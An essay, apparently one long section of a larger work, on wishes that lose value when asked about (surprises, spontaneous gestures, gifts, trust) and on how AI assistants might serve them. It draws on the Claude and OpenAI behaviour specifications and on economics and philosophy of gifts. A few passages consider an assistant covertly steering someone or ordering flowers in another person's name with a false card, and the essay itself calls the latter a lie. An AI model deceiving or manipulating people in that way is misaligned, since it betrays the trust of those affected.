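# Values that asking destroys: how AI assistants can serve wishes that should not be asked about

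## Which goods can be spoiled by asking about them?

A *good spoiled by asking* is something people want that loses some of its worth when someone asks about it or requests it, even if it then arrives exactly as described. For example, if someone asks the guest of honour whether she would like a surprise party, she can no longer have quite the same party, whatever she answers. Spontaneous gestures, thoughtful gifts and other people's trust seem to be similar. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have worked on parts of this problem. It now also concerns the designers of AI assistants, which are programs that run on large language models and shop, plan, write and book things for a user, because the obvious way for such a program to learn what someone wants is to ask.

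Suppose that Ana has an AI assistant, and that she wants to give her partner Ben something he will love for his fortieth birthday next month. If she asked him what he would like, he would name a particular pair of binoculars, and they would suit him. But asking would spoil part of the gift, because Ben would unwrap something he had chosen himself and Ana would only have bought it.

The assistant can stand in any of three positions here, and the question that does the damage changes with the position.

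In the simplest case, an assistant helps Ana give Ben a surprise gift. It can ask Ana nearly anything, including her budget, what Ben reads and what he returned to the shop last year, without spoiling the surprise. Only a question to Ben would spoil it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for its model Claude, defines a "principal" as someone on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions carry weight. Claude should still consider other people's interests, but it does not represent them. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without arguing that side's case. Here Ana is the principal and Ben is a third party, though an unusual one, because the purpose of Ana's request is to please him.

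Ben has his own assistant, and he wants Ana to know him well enough that he need not tell her what he would like. He may have mentioned the binoculars to his assistant without any harm, because the assistant is not Ana. But the assistant could spoil his wish by sending her a wish list. Ana's assistant could also query Ben's, and the two programs could settle the matter in a second without either person asking the other anything. Ana would then know what Ben wants, but he would have told her through an intermediary. It is hard to say whether he would mind that as much as telling her directly.

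In the third position, the assistant acts for Ana, who wants a surprise herself. She has a free Saturday and wants the assistant to fill it without telling her how. The user and the recipient are now the same person, so questions that were harmless before become harmful. Each time the assistant checks a detail with her, such as whether she minds heights, it gives away a little of the day, so it might do better to ask Ben.

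### Stated and inferred preferences

*Explicit elicitation* means finding out what someone wants by asking them directly or having them state it. The result is a *stated preference*. An *inferred preference* is a wish that an assistant attributes to someone from behaviour, context or past remarks, without a direct answer. The same words can state a preference or be evidence for an inferred one. If Ana asks Ben what he wants for his birthday and he says "I'd love a pair of binoculars", he has stated a preference. If he said it in March while watching a stranger use binoculars to follow a heron across a lake, he was commenting on what he saw, and Ana would be making an inference if she concluded in October that he wants a pair for his birthday. That inference may be a good one, but he may also have bought a pair in June.

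OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the revision, reports that the model should keep what a user said separate from what it has concluded, and should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher standing. So if Ana says "no gadgets this year", the model should follow that instruction regardless of the heron.

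Some research on "implicit preferences" overlooks wishes that asking can spoil. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a set of travel-planning tasks for testing assistants, defines these preferences as ones the user knows but the assistant cannot observe unless it draws them out in conversation. A simulated traveller has a profile with entries such as favourite cuisine, preferred type of hotel and whether children are coming, and reveals none of it until the assistant asks. This is a sensible way to reward good questions, but it assumes that the assistant can learn a preference only by asking, and that satisfying a wish is worth as much after the question as before. Those assumptions are safe for hotels but not for Ben's birthday.

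### Why assistants ask

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes current assistants as moving from guessing what users leave out of their requests toward asking clarifying questions before recommending anything. In one example, a customer needs a smart lock fitted within a week, and the question is whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. Either answer helps, and asking doesn't make the lock any less useful to the customer, which is true of most things people want from an assistant.

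The first argument for asking is accuracy. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. According to KIberblick, the 2026 revision takes the same approach. An agent that pays a user's bills automatically should still stop and check if the payee's bank details have changed.

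Asking also respects the user's authority, which is a separate reason to ask, because even a correct guess can be presumptuous. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's right to decide things within their own life, to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI takes a similar view. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version saying that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The model may help a user reflect, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has made. When the user answers a question, they make the choice themselves, so the model doesn't need a forecast.

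But developers want more than obedience to stated wishes. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models also need to understand intentions and values, so that they can judge well when instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the aim as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word, and reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully live up to the document. These two demands conflict in the case of Ben's birthday. Part of what Ana wants is for Ben not to hear about it, but she is unlikely to say so, because any friend helping her would take it for granted. The assistant therefore usually has to infer the wish that nobody ask.

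Assistants ask less than this guidance suggests. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still scarce, and Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did far less than people do to establish a shared understanding, and carried on as if they already had one. This should not be mistaken for tact. An assistant that doesn't question Ben only because it never questions anybody has not distinguished his birthday from a smart lock, and it will also get the lock wrong by failing to ask.

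### What asking would take away

A surprise needs a recipient who does not see it coming. If Ana asks Ben whether he would prefer Lisbon or Porto, he learns that there is a trip, whatever he answers. "What would you like?" reveals less, since Ben is about to turn forty and expects a present anyway, but his answer then determines what the present is. However, not all surprising gifts are perfect gifts, as Vanhamme (2021) points out, and a drum kit could surprise Ben without being something he wants.

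Spontaneity is one good that asking can spoil. Ben occasionally comes home on an ordinary Tuesday with peonies. If Ana asked for them, she would get equally fresh peonies from the same stall, but the gesture would no longer come from him. She values something close to an *unprompted act*, one that somebody does without the beneficiary having requested it or been asked about it. An unprompted act need not be spontaneous, though. Ana might spend six weeks planning a party for Ben that he never requested or was asked about. Or Ben's assistant might remind him every third Tuesday to buy flowers. Nobody would have asked Ana anything, but she might still feel cheated if she found the reminder.

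How much asking spoils a gift depends on what one thinks a gift is for. The literary scholar Mark Osteen compares two accounts of the perfect gift. In James Carrier's, the gift is free of constraint and the object itself matters little. In Russell Belk's, the giver must sacrifice something, and the gift must suit the recipient, go beyond mere sustenance (fancy fruit rather than a bag of potatoes), and surprise and delight. If Ana asks Ben to pick the binoculars, they will suit him better, they will still be a luxury, and she will spend the same money. But the surprise is lost, and perhaps some of the sacrifice too, if the time she would have spent working out what he wanted was part of the gift. A recipient who mainly wants good binoculars loses almost nothing.

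Trust, in the sense that matters here, is a willingness to rely on someone without checking, so asking for proof threatens it. Suppose Ben comes in late and says he was at work. Ana can take his word, or she can have her assistant compare his story with their shared calendar. If the two match, she knows where he was, but she has stopped relying on him on that point. If Ben finds out, he has lost something even though he told the truth. Asking "do you trust me?" works no better, because a "yes" is little evidence of trust. Couples still ask each other how the day went all the time without harming trust, because they aren't asking for proof.

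### Other reasons not to ask

Many good reasons for not asking a question have nothing to do with spoiling the good. To test whether asking would spoil it, we can suppose that the person answers immediately, truthfully, gladly and without effort, and then gets exactly what they named. If they end up as well off as they would have been getting the same thing without being asked, the question didn't spoil the good, and the objection was to something else about asking.

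People often object to a question because it interrupts them, as when Ana's assistant asks which excess she prefers on her car insurance while she is giving a presentation. Engineers have long dealt with this sort of problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's principles for systems that share the initiative with their users. Under these principles, a system should use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, while taking into account the burden on the user. On this view, a question is worth the effort and attention it takes if the answer leads to better decisions. Ana's insurance policy is no worse because she chose the excess. Waiting until the evening to ask her would avoid most of the disruption, but waiting until then to ask Ben about his present would achieve nothing.

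Other matters are private. An assistant booking dinner for six might serve the guests better if it knew which of them was pregnant or had given up drinking, but it should not send them a questionnaire to find out. KIberblick reports an example from the Model Spec in which a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not mention it in a draft to her colleagues. The harm depends on who learns the fact, so a guest could tell one discreet person and enjoy the dinner just as much.

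Sometimes the person does not know the answer. Askell and colleagues say Claude should attend to preferences that users might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for example, presumably also wants the code to stay in the same language, but would never think to say so. If she did mention it, the repaired code would be just as welcome. When people don't know the answer, it helps to give them something to react to, such as a few examples or a first draft. If Ben has no idea what he wants for his fortieth birthday, pictures of three possible presents would help him find out, but they would also show him what he might be getting.

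Real cases mix these reasons. Say Ben has not spoken to his brother in years and partly wants him at the party. The subject is painful, Ben may not know what he wants, and the invitation might mean more to him if Ana thought of it herself than if she checked with him first. An assistant that treated this as a purely private matter would look for a gentler way to ask him. That would spare his feelings, but the invitation would still be one that Ana had cleared with him. Asking might still be right, given how badly things could go if she invited his brother on a wrong guess.

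The case for this loss has so far rested on how such cases strike people, who are easily sentimental about presents. Ben might be a little less moved by the binoculars he asked for and still use them every weekend for ten years. We need to know whether the loss is real, and whether it is large enough to matter compared with the accuracy gained by asking. Much of the answer has had to come from intuition, since as late as 2021 Vanhamme wrote that no research directly studied surprising gifts given and received. We also need to know whether an assistant can do better by not asking. It would have to infer what Ben wants from what he has said and done, and if it infers badly, Ana spares him the question but buys him the wrong present, such as the drum kit.

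## Why would stating a wish destroy what is wished for?

Scholars in several fields offer different explanations of how stating a wish can damage the thing wished for. Asking may give the recipient information she wanted not to have, or change what prompts an act. It may say aloud something that a social practice needs people to leave unspoken. Or answering may alter the taste that the asker hoped to learn about. An assistant needs to know which problem it faces, because a precaution against one can be useless against another. For instance, hiding from Ana the reminder that prompted Ben to give her peonies keeps the flowers a surprise, but the gesture still came from a reminder.

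### Wishes that include not knowing

Surprise is the simplest case. Part of what Ana wants from her secretly planned Saturday is not to know the plan beforehand. This wish isn't paradoxical, and Ana can even state it safely, because she learns nothing about the day by saying "surprise me."

The damage here comes entirely from what the recipient learns, so we can test for it by imagining that she forgets. Suppose someone asked Ana two years ago whether she minds heights, and she has since forgotten the conversation. If a morning of paragliding delights her as much as it would have if nobody had asked, the only thing wrong with the question was the information it gave her. Forgetting would not fully solve the problem with the peonies. If Ana asked Ben for them and then forgot, she would enjoy them as a spontaneous gesture, but Ben would still be carrying out a request.

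### Wishes about where an act came from

The best-known example of this second problem is the command "Be spontaneous!", which Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson (1967) analysed as a paradox in *Pragmatics of human communication*. Suppose Ana says it to Ben. He can't comply, because if he does nothing, he disobeys her, and if he does something, he does it because she told him to, so it isn't spontaneous. Parents create the same paradox when they tell a child not to be so obedient, as does anyone who says "you ought to love me". Watzlawick and his co-authors thought such commands did most harm when the person could neither leave the relationship nor point out the contradiction. Ben can usually point it out, so the command only irritates him.

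The social theorist Jon Elster described a more general pattern in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he called a state an *essential by-product* if it arises only from acts done for other ends. *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), the chapter on this idea in the reissued book, explains that trying to produce such a state prevents it. In the first version of the argument, published in 1981, Elster imagined a writer who wants posterity to admire him as a diarist of unrivalled sincerity. Elster thought this wish was as confused as wanting to be well known as an anonymous donor.

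Elster described two mistakes about these states. One is to try to bring them about because they are so desirable, as Ben would if he set himself a reminder to be spontaneous. The other is to see such a state and assume that somebody must have aimed at it. An assistant might make the second mistake if it noticed that Ana is happiest in the weeks when Ben brings flowers and concluded that he brings them to cheer her up. He may only have walked past the stall and remembered that she likes peonies, and that may be why they please her.

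Some wishes depend on where an act came from without involving any impossibility. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who arrives at a garden party and spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host put her in it, but if the choice is hers, she takes a plainer one. A theory that looks only at who ends up in which chair would call her inconsistent, since she seems to prefer the comfortable chair to the plain one and also the plain one to the comfortable one. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may reasonably depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He called this *chooser dependence*. Once the description of each outcome includes the chooser, the guest has a single consistent ranking:

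comfortable chair, host chooses > plain chair, guest chooses > comfortable chair, guest chooses

The guest is therefore maximising after all. Her ranking also shows why asking her would mislead the host. If he asks "which chair would you like?", he gives her the choice, and she will sincerely name the plain one. He would learn what she is willing to take for herself, when he wanted to know what she would be glad to receive.

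We can recognise this kind of wish by imagining that the truth comes out afterwards. Suppose Ana discovers in December that an assistant prompted the peonies she received in October. They still surprised her at the time, but she now knows that the gesture she was grateful for never took place. A sceptic could reply that she had two happy months and lost only an illusion, so the harm lay in finding out. If people's experiences are all that matter, this is correct, and wishes about origin are really wishes about what people believe. But then it is hard to explain why the discovery should upset her. It upsets her because she cared about what Ben did, and not only about how she felt. She may also have taken the flowers as evidence about him, as economists who treat gifts as signals would say.

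### Practices that work only while their terms stay unspoken

In both of these explanations, somebody's information or motives change. But some things should go unsaid even when both people already know them. The classic material on this comes from the anthropology of gifts. In *The Gift* (1925), Marcel Mauss compared societies in Polynesia, Melanesia and the American north-west, and argued that gifts there seemed voluntary but were in fact obligatory. People had to give, accept and return gifts, or they lost standing. Mauss thought that modern societies kept much of this. People who receive a Christmas card from a neighbour, for example, often feel they have to send one back.

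If the return is obligatory, a gift is not obviously different from a loan. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had done fieldwork among the Kabyle in Algeria, argued in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972) that much of the difference lies in timing. Someone who returns a gift at once, or returns the identical thing, in effect refuses it. If the return comes later and takes another form, both sides can treat it as a fresh act of generosity. Bourdieu later wrote of a taboo on making things explicit. For instance, people take the price tag off a present, although the recipient knows it cost money and could probably guess how much.

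Suppose Ben spent about £200 on Ana's birthday in May. In October she is thinking of spending roughly the same on him, as the two of them have done for years. If Ben now said "about two hundred would be right, since that's what I spent on you", he would only be stating the rule they both follow, but the binoculars she bought him would then feel like repayment of a debt. To check whether the act of speaking causes the harm, we can suppose that everyone already knows what the speaker is about to say. If saying it still does harm, the harm can't come from the content.

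Pure examples are hard to find, though. Ana learns from Ben's remark that he keeps count, or at least that he is the kind of person who would say so. Part of what looks like a broken taboo may therefore be ordinary bad news about someone's motives. The taboo also varies widely. Colleagues who draw names for a Christmas exchange announce a £10 limit in advance, and nobody thinks the presents are worse for it. Bourdieu's account fits gifts between people who want to see their relationship as something other than a series of exchanges, but it explains much less about other gifts.

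The philosopher Jacques Derrida went much further in *Given Time* (1991). He started from the idea that a gift must bring the giver nothing in return. But if the recipient recognises it as a gift, her gratitude or sense of debt is already a kind of return. If the giver recognises it, he can congratulate himself on his generosity, which is also a return. So the gift is annulled if either of them recognises it as one. Derrida called the gift "the impossible" but thought it still worth thinking about and desiring, and he did not conclude that people should stop giving presents.

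Derrida's argument doesn't explain why asking spoils gifts, because it applies equally to gifts nobody asked about. Ben will know that his birthday parcel is a gift whether or not he chose what is inside. If recognising a gift annuls it, as Derrida argues, then it is annulled in both cases and asking Ben does no further damage. But the puzzle was that one of these presents seems better than the other. If ordinary birthday presents are gifts, as nearly everyone supposes, then people can recognise a gift without annulling it, and Derrida's first premise is too strict. A defender could answer that ordinary presents are really exchanges and that Derrida meant something purer, but then his claim is no longer about the kind of present Ana was trying to give. These objections don't affect a more modest point, close to Bourdieu's, that a gift gets worse as the return becomes more prominent.

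### Answers that change the taste

So far, Ben's liking for binoculars has stayed the same whatever anyone asked him. Some psychologists have suspected that questions can change even what a person likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested this idea in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* by giving away posters.

Forty-three women who were undergraduates at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two students, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 wrote about their degree subject, choice of university and career plans. All the students then rated the posters from 1 to 9. The experimenter announced that the study was over, told each student to take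 home a free copy of whichever poster she liked best, and left the room while she picked one.

In the control group, 20 of the 21 students (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. A different experimenter telephoned the students an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a standardised scale, where zero is the average, satisfaction was 0.26 in the control group and −0.26 among the reason-givers, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifty.

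Wilson and colleagues think that the students wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is appealing about water lilies. Students who gave reasons listed about twice as many points in favour of the humorous posters as against them, and the opinion implied by a student's reasons correlated strongly with her later ratings (0.93). On this account, the students adopted the opinion that their reasons suggested and chose a poster to match. Then they took it home, stopped analysing it, and went back to seeing posters the way they always had. Wilson and colleagues grant that this last step still needs a direct test.

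The experimenter threw the written reasons into a bin before the students rated anything, which separates this explanation from the other three. Nobody acted on the reasons or learned a secret from them, and no giver was involved. To test whether answering changes a person's taste, we can imagine that she writes her answer down and then destroys it. If she still ends up less satisfied, the harm came from answering.

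The study is small, and all its participants were women at one university. The loss of satisfaction appeared mostly among students who had taken few art courses (−0.54 for the reason-givers and 0.21 for the controls) and nearly vanished among the others, but with so few people, this difference between students with few and many art courses is uncertain. Two earlier experiments support the same mechanism. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to judge strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. A second experiment, with 243 students and a list of college courses, also found that analysing reasons moved people away from expert opinion. But both experiments came from the same research programme and measured agreement with experts instead of later satisfaction. They therefore do not replicate the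 poster result, which needs an independent repetition with many more people.

Even at face value, the finding shows only that explaining a preference does harm. The control group also stated their preferences, by rating every poster on a scale, and they were content with what they took home. Wilson and colleagues cite other work in which concentrating on feelings, without trying to account for them, did not disrupt people's attitudes. They also expect explanation to do no harm with an object like a can opener, because the reasons that come to mind for liking one are probably the real ones. Asking "Which of these do you like?" therefore looks much safer than asking "Why?"

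It is also doubtful that asking spoiled the posters themselves, since many of the students who gave reasons ended up with a different poster. Those who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than the controls who took one (−0.10 against 0.23), which hints that giving reasons made the same object less satisfying. But these students had put themselves in that group by choosing a painting, so the comparison proves little. Mostly the experiment shows that a question can lead to a worse answer. A simpler way this can happen is that the question makes someone answer too soon. Sen observed that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, and if Ana presses Ben at breakfast, he will name something even if he hasn't decided what he wants.

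### Whether a helper can produce what the person cannot

Elster's central case is a person who tries to produce a state in himself, whereas an assistant acts for someone else. Elster considered the objection that people can get around the difficulty by indirect means, which he called technologies for self-management. Someone who can't fall asleep by willing it can take a pill. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave like believers until they believed. Elster accepted that such methods exist but thought them limited. He wrote the chapter partly to correct his earlier enthusiasm for the idea that people can choose their characters. One difficulty is that the method may work only if the person forgets having used it. Ana could plan her own surprise party if she could then erase the plan from her memory.

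If Ana has a helper, she doesn't have to forget the plan for her own surprise, because the helper can know it while she doesn't. Ben can deliberately surprise her by booking a venue without telling her. So surprise is not an essential by-product in Elster's strict sense, since people often surprise others on purpose, even though they can't do the same for themselves.

Sleep works similarly. Watzlawick and colleagues describe symptom prescription, a technique in which the therapist tells the patient to produce the symptom on purpose. An insomniac who follows the instruction to stay awake stops trying to fall asleep, and the trying may have been what kept her awake. The therapist wanted her to sleep all along, but this does no harm, because her sleep is equally good whoever planned it.

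Elster argued that people also defeat themselves when they try to bring about such states in others, whether by command or by behaving in ways designed to impress. Suppose Ana wants Ben to think of her without a prompt, and her assistant sends him a message suggesting flowers. If he buys them, he is acting on the message. A more skilful or discreet assistant would make no difference, because Ana wanted the idea to start with Ben. The assistant could be less direct and recommend a walk home that passes the flower stall. That leaves more of the idea to Ben, though less if he guesses why he is taking that route.

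Elster also asked whether someone could get the desired effect by faking the behaviour that normally produces it. An assistant could order peonies in Ben's name with a card saying that he had seen them and thought of her. Ana might be just as pleased, but Ben would not have made the gesture she thought he had, and someone would have lied to her.

A helper therefore escapes the paradox when the good depends on what the recipient knows or is trying to do, but not when it depends on why the helper or some third person acts. This is why an assistant can obey "surprise me", while nobody can obey "be spontaneous". The garden party is an especially favourable case because the guest wants only that somebody else should choose, so a host who guesses right gives her everything she wanted. Unspoken rules are harder to classify. Ana's assistant and Ben's could agree on roughly equal budgets for presents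 without either person mentioning money. But Bourdieu wrote about people who avoid saying such things to each other, and it is unclear whether the practice would survive if the couple knew their assistants were saying them.

### Goods that asking rules out and goods it only reduces

In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes two reasons trying can fail. Stendhal wanted to be natural and the Dadaists wanted to be spontaneous, and neither could succeed by trying, because of what those words mean. An insomniac who tries to sleep also fails, but only because of how humans happen to work. We might have been able to fall asleep at will. Holton places relaxing and being modest somewhere in between.

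The same division applies to asking. However tactful the question, Ben cannot spontaneously do what Ana has just requested, and a party cannot surprise her once she has approved the guest list. These losses are certain because the goods are, by definition, spontaneous or unforeseen. The poster effect is causal. It seems to vary with training and with the object, and a differently worded question might avoid it.

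However, even when asking is certain to destroy something, it usually destroys only part of the good. Asking rules out "a party she didn't foresee" or "flowers he thought of himself", but her friends still come to the party, and the peonies still last a week. Ben can also still think of flowers himself next month, even if he is asked for them this Tuesday. How much asking reduces the worth of the whole depends on how much of the value lay in the part that was lost.

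Asking for something sometimes destroys nearly all of its value. If Ana says "tell me I look nice", Ben can say the exact words she hoped for and she will gain almost nothing, because a compliment, unlike a gift of flowers or binoculars, leaves her with nothing else to enjoy. Apologies are similar, although a person who has had to demand one may still want it on the record. At the other extreme, a guest who gives up waiting for her host to offer the good chair and takes it herself will be just as comfortable, though she may feel a little greedy.

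| Explanation | Example | What would have to stay unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| The wish includes not knowing | Ana's surprise Saturday | The details of the day, but only to Ana |
| The wish includes where the act came from | Ben's peonies; the best chair at the garden party | The request, to the person who would act on it |
| The practice works only while its terms stay unspoken | Birthday presents of about equal value | The rule that both people already follow |
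| Answering changes the taste | Choosing a poster to take home | The reasons for liking it, even on paper that nobody reads |

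## Is a gift worth less when it was requested?

If Ana asks Ben what he wants, she loses the surprise and the chance to show that she knows him, but if she doesn't ask, she may buy something he doesn't want. Economists have spent more than thirty years measuring the cost of unsuitable presents. Far fewer studies compare requested presents with unrequested ones, and their results conflict.

### The cost of guessing wrong

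Suppose Ana has £200 to spend. If she gave Ben the cash, he could buy the binoculars or anything else at that price. If she buys him an object, the best she can usually do is pick what he would have picked. Waldfogel (1993) used this argument in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* to treat presents as a source of *deadweight loss*, the price of a gift minus what the recipient thinks it is worth. A £200 present that Ben values at £150 has a deadweight loss of £50. Waldfogel also calculated each gift's "yield", the recipient's value divided by the price, which is 75% here.

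A gift's yield can exceed 100%. If Ben has never thought of watching birds, Ana might introduce him to it with a gift he likes better than anything he would have bought himself. Waldfogel accepted that this happens when the giver knows the recipient well and the recipient doesn't know everything he might enjoy, but thought losses were more likely.

Waldfogel tested the idea on students at Yale. In January 1993, 86 of them estimated what givers had paid for all their holiday presents, and then said the most they would pay for the same things if they didn't have them. The averages were $438 and $313. In March, 58 students named the amount of cash that would have been just as good as each present. The average student's presents had cost an estimated $509 and were worth $462 in cash to the student. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel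 expected the January question to overstate the loss and the March question to understate it. He concluded that holiday giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of gifts.

The loss varied with the giver. Leaving out cash, gifts from grandparents, aunts and uncles had average yields of 63–64%, against about 86% for parents and siblings, 92% for partners and 99% for friends. At those rates, a £200 present loses about £74 of its value if it comes from a grandparent and £17 if it comes from a partner. Asking therefore helps most when the giver knows the recipient least. The figure for partners is based on only eight gifts, though, and the yields of friends' gifts had a standard deviation of 82 percentage points, so despite the high average, some of those gifts must have been worth far less to the recipient than they cost.

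Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1996) repeated the exercise with graduate students and staff at Harvard and with members of the public, and got the opposite result. They asked each person about three gifts and how much money would have made them "equally happy". On average, recipients valued the gifts at more than twice their cost. Waldfogel replied that people who may list only three gifts will think of their favourites. Bradley Ruffle and Orit Tykocinski (2000) later found that people gave higher valuations when asked what would make them "equally happy" than when asked Waldfogel's question about indifference.

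John List and Jason Shogren (1998) tried to avoid hypothetical questions by having 36 students bring their Christmas presents to a laboratory and offering real money for them in an auction. The students again valued the gifts above their cost. The American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015) points out that this may partly reflect the "endowment effect", people's reluctance to part with something once they own it.

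All these researchers relied on recipients to guess what the giver had paid. Principe and Eisenhauer (2009), in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*, collected valuations of 476 Christmas gifts from 105 students in New York State, then had the students find out the real prices as homework. The guesses were almost exactly right on average ($228 against $225 for gifts other than cash and gift cards), so bad guessing does not explain the earlier disagreement.

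| Study | Who answered | How they valued the gifts | Average value as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldfogel, January 1993 | 86 Yale students | The most they would pay for them | 66% |
| Waldfogel, March 1993 | 58 Yale students | Cash that would be just as good | 87% |
| Solnick and Hemenway, 1996 | Harvard students and staff, and the public | Cash that would make them "equally happy" | 214% (median 111%) |
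| Waldfogel's reply, 1996 | Students | A revised survey | 93% |
| List and Shogren, 1998 | 36 Florida students | Bids in a real auction | 121–135% |
| Principe and Eisenhauer, 2009 | 105 New York students | The most they would pay, and the least they would accept | 93%, using real prices |

Estimates that show a loss have shrunk to about 7%. That may understate the gain from asking, because people usually value what they buy at more than its price. In 2005, Waldfogel compared gifts with people's own purchases and estimated that gifts produce 10–18% less value per dollar. This is probably the fairer comparison, because a present that Ben has named is close to a purchase of his own. For a £200 present, the gain from asking would then be about £20 to £36.

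### What the surveys left out

Most of these researchers told people to ignore sentimental value. Waldfogel's January question began "Apart from any sentimental value of the items". Principe and Eisenhauer defend the instruction by pointing out that someone who treasures a present because of who gave it might have treasured a different present from the same person even more. This defense works if sentiment depends only on the giver, because it is then the same for every present Ana might buy. But the claim here is that sentiment also depends on how she came to choose the present. If Ben would feel differently about binoculars she thought of than about binoculars he requested, the researchers measured the benefit of asking but excluded the sentimental value that asking removes.

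Waldfogel also left out the giver's pleasure, saying openly that he was concerned only with the recipient. Birg and Pommeranz surveyed students at Göttingen for *The deadweight loss of christmas* and estimated that the average present, priced at €36, brought the giver a surplus of €10. A large majority of these givers preferred giving an object to giving money. Ana may enjoy searching for something Ben will love, and she loses that pleasure if he sends her a link.

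Requests can also remove a more practical benefit. Reinstein (2014) argues in *The Economics of the Gift* that a present lets people who feel guilty about buying themselves luxuries enjoy one they did not choose. Someone who would never spend $100 on champagne can drink a bottle that arrives as a gift. Reinstein adds that this argument weakens if recipients can direct what they get, because they could have asked for socks instead. Ben may think good binoculars are an extravagance. If Ana buys them unprompted, he can enjoy them, but if he has to name them, he has chosen the extravagance himself. He might then ask for something plainer, much as Sen's guest wanted the best chair only if the host offered it.

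### What a present shows about the giver

To explain why people give objects when cash seems more efficient, economists have often treated gifts as signals. A *signal* is an act that reveals something about the actor because other kinds of actor would be less likely to do it. If someone who never listened to Ben would be unlikely to think of binoculars, Ana shows him that she listens by buying them.

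*The non-monetary nature of gifts* (Prendergast and Stole, 2001) models givers who buy objects to show how well they know the recipient's preferences, even though the recipient would value the money more. They do this even when they could give cash and say what they would have bought. Buying the object is more convincing than claiming to have had a good idea, because the giver wastes money if the idea is bad.

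Ellingsen and Johannesson (2010), in *Conspicuous Generosity*, point out that the model applies only when the recipient's wishes are not too well known. Once Ben has named the binoculars, an inattentive partner could buy them as easily as an attentive one, so the purchase no longer shows that Ana knows him.

Colin Camerer had offered a different explanation in 1988, arguing that the inefficiency of presents is useful. People who receive gifts are usually expected to give something in return, as Mauss had stressed, so someone could start friendships simply to collect things. If the presents aren't worth much to the person who receives them, only people who want the relationship will bother. On this account, Ben's willingness to go on exchanging slightly wrong presents with Ana shows that he values the relationship and isn't just after things like the binoculars. If they always got what they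 asked for, their presents would be weaker evidence of commitment. This seems more relevant to new relationships than to a couple who already share a calendar.

Ellingsen and Johannesson themselves started from a puzzle about requests. People who are moving house ask their friends to carry boxes, but they don't ask the same friends to pay for professional movers, even when that would cost everyone less. In their model, some people are generous and others selfish, and everyone wants to look generous. A generous person must therefore give enough that a selfish person would not find it worth copying:

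- **With money:** what the gift costs a selfish giver = the esteem it would earn him
- **With time:** what the gift costs a selfish giver + how much he dislikes the effort = the esteem it would earn him

Ellingsen and Johannesson assume that selfish people dislike spending time on others more than generous people do. This makes selfish people less willing to give time, so a generous friend can prove his generosity with a smaller gift of time than of money.

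This explains why friends prefer to give time, but not why the person who is moving asks for time when she would usually rather have money. Ellingsen and Johannesson answer that people care more about impressing someone generous than someone selfish. Asking for money makes her look selfish, so her friends care less about impressing her.

So an act can still be a signal when it was requested. If Ana asks Ben to help carry a piano up four flights of stairs, he cannot show that he guessed she needed help, but he can still show that he will give up his Saturday for her. Ellingsen and Johannesson even find that a generous friend may welcome a demanding request because it gives him a chance to prove himself. A requested present mainly loses its value as evidence that the giver knew what the recipient wanted. If Ben requests a present, Ana may also learn something about him from the request, particularly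 if he asks for binoculars that cost £900.

Ellingsen and Johannesson also use their model to partly answer Elster, who thought that trying to impress others is self-defeating. They argue that a giver who wants to impress can succeed even if everyone knows he wants to. His wish for esteem leads him to give more than kindness alone would, but a selfish person would not think it worthwhile to give as much, so the gift still reveals kindness. They agree with Elster that a gift fails to impress if the recipient can tell that impressing her was its only purpose.

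### When losing a signal is a loss

It is tempting to conclude that asking harms Ben because it deprives him of evidence that Ana is attentive. But the evidence could also have been bad. Imagine the two of them a few months into their relationship, when Ben can't yet tell what kind of partner she is. Suppose half of all givers are attentive, and that without asking, an attentive giver finds the right present with probability 0.8 and an inattentive one with probability 0.2. If Ana's unprompted present is right, Ben should revise his belief that she is attentive by Bayes's rule:

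(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

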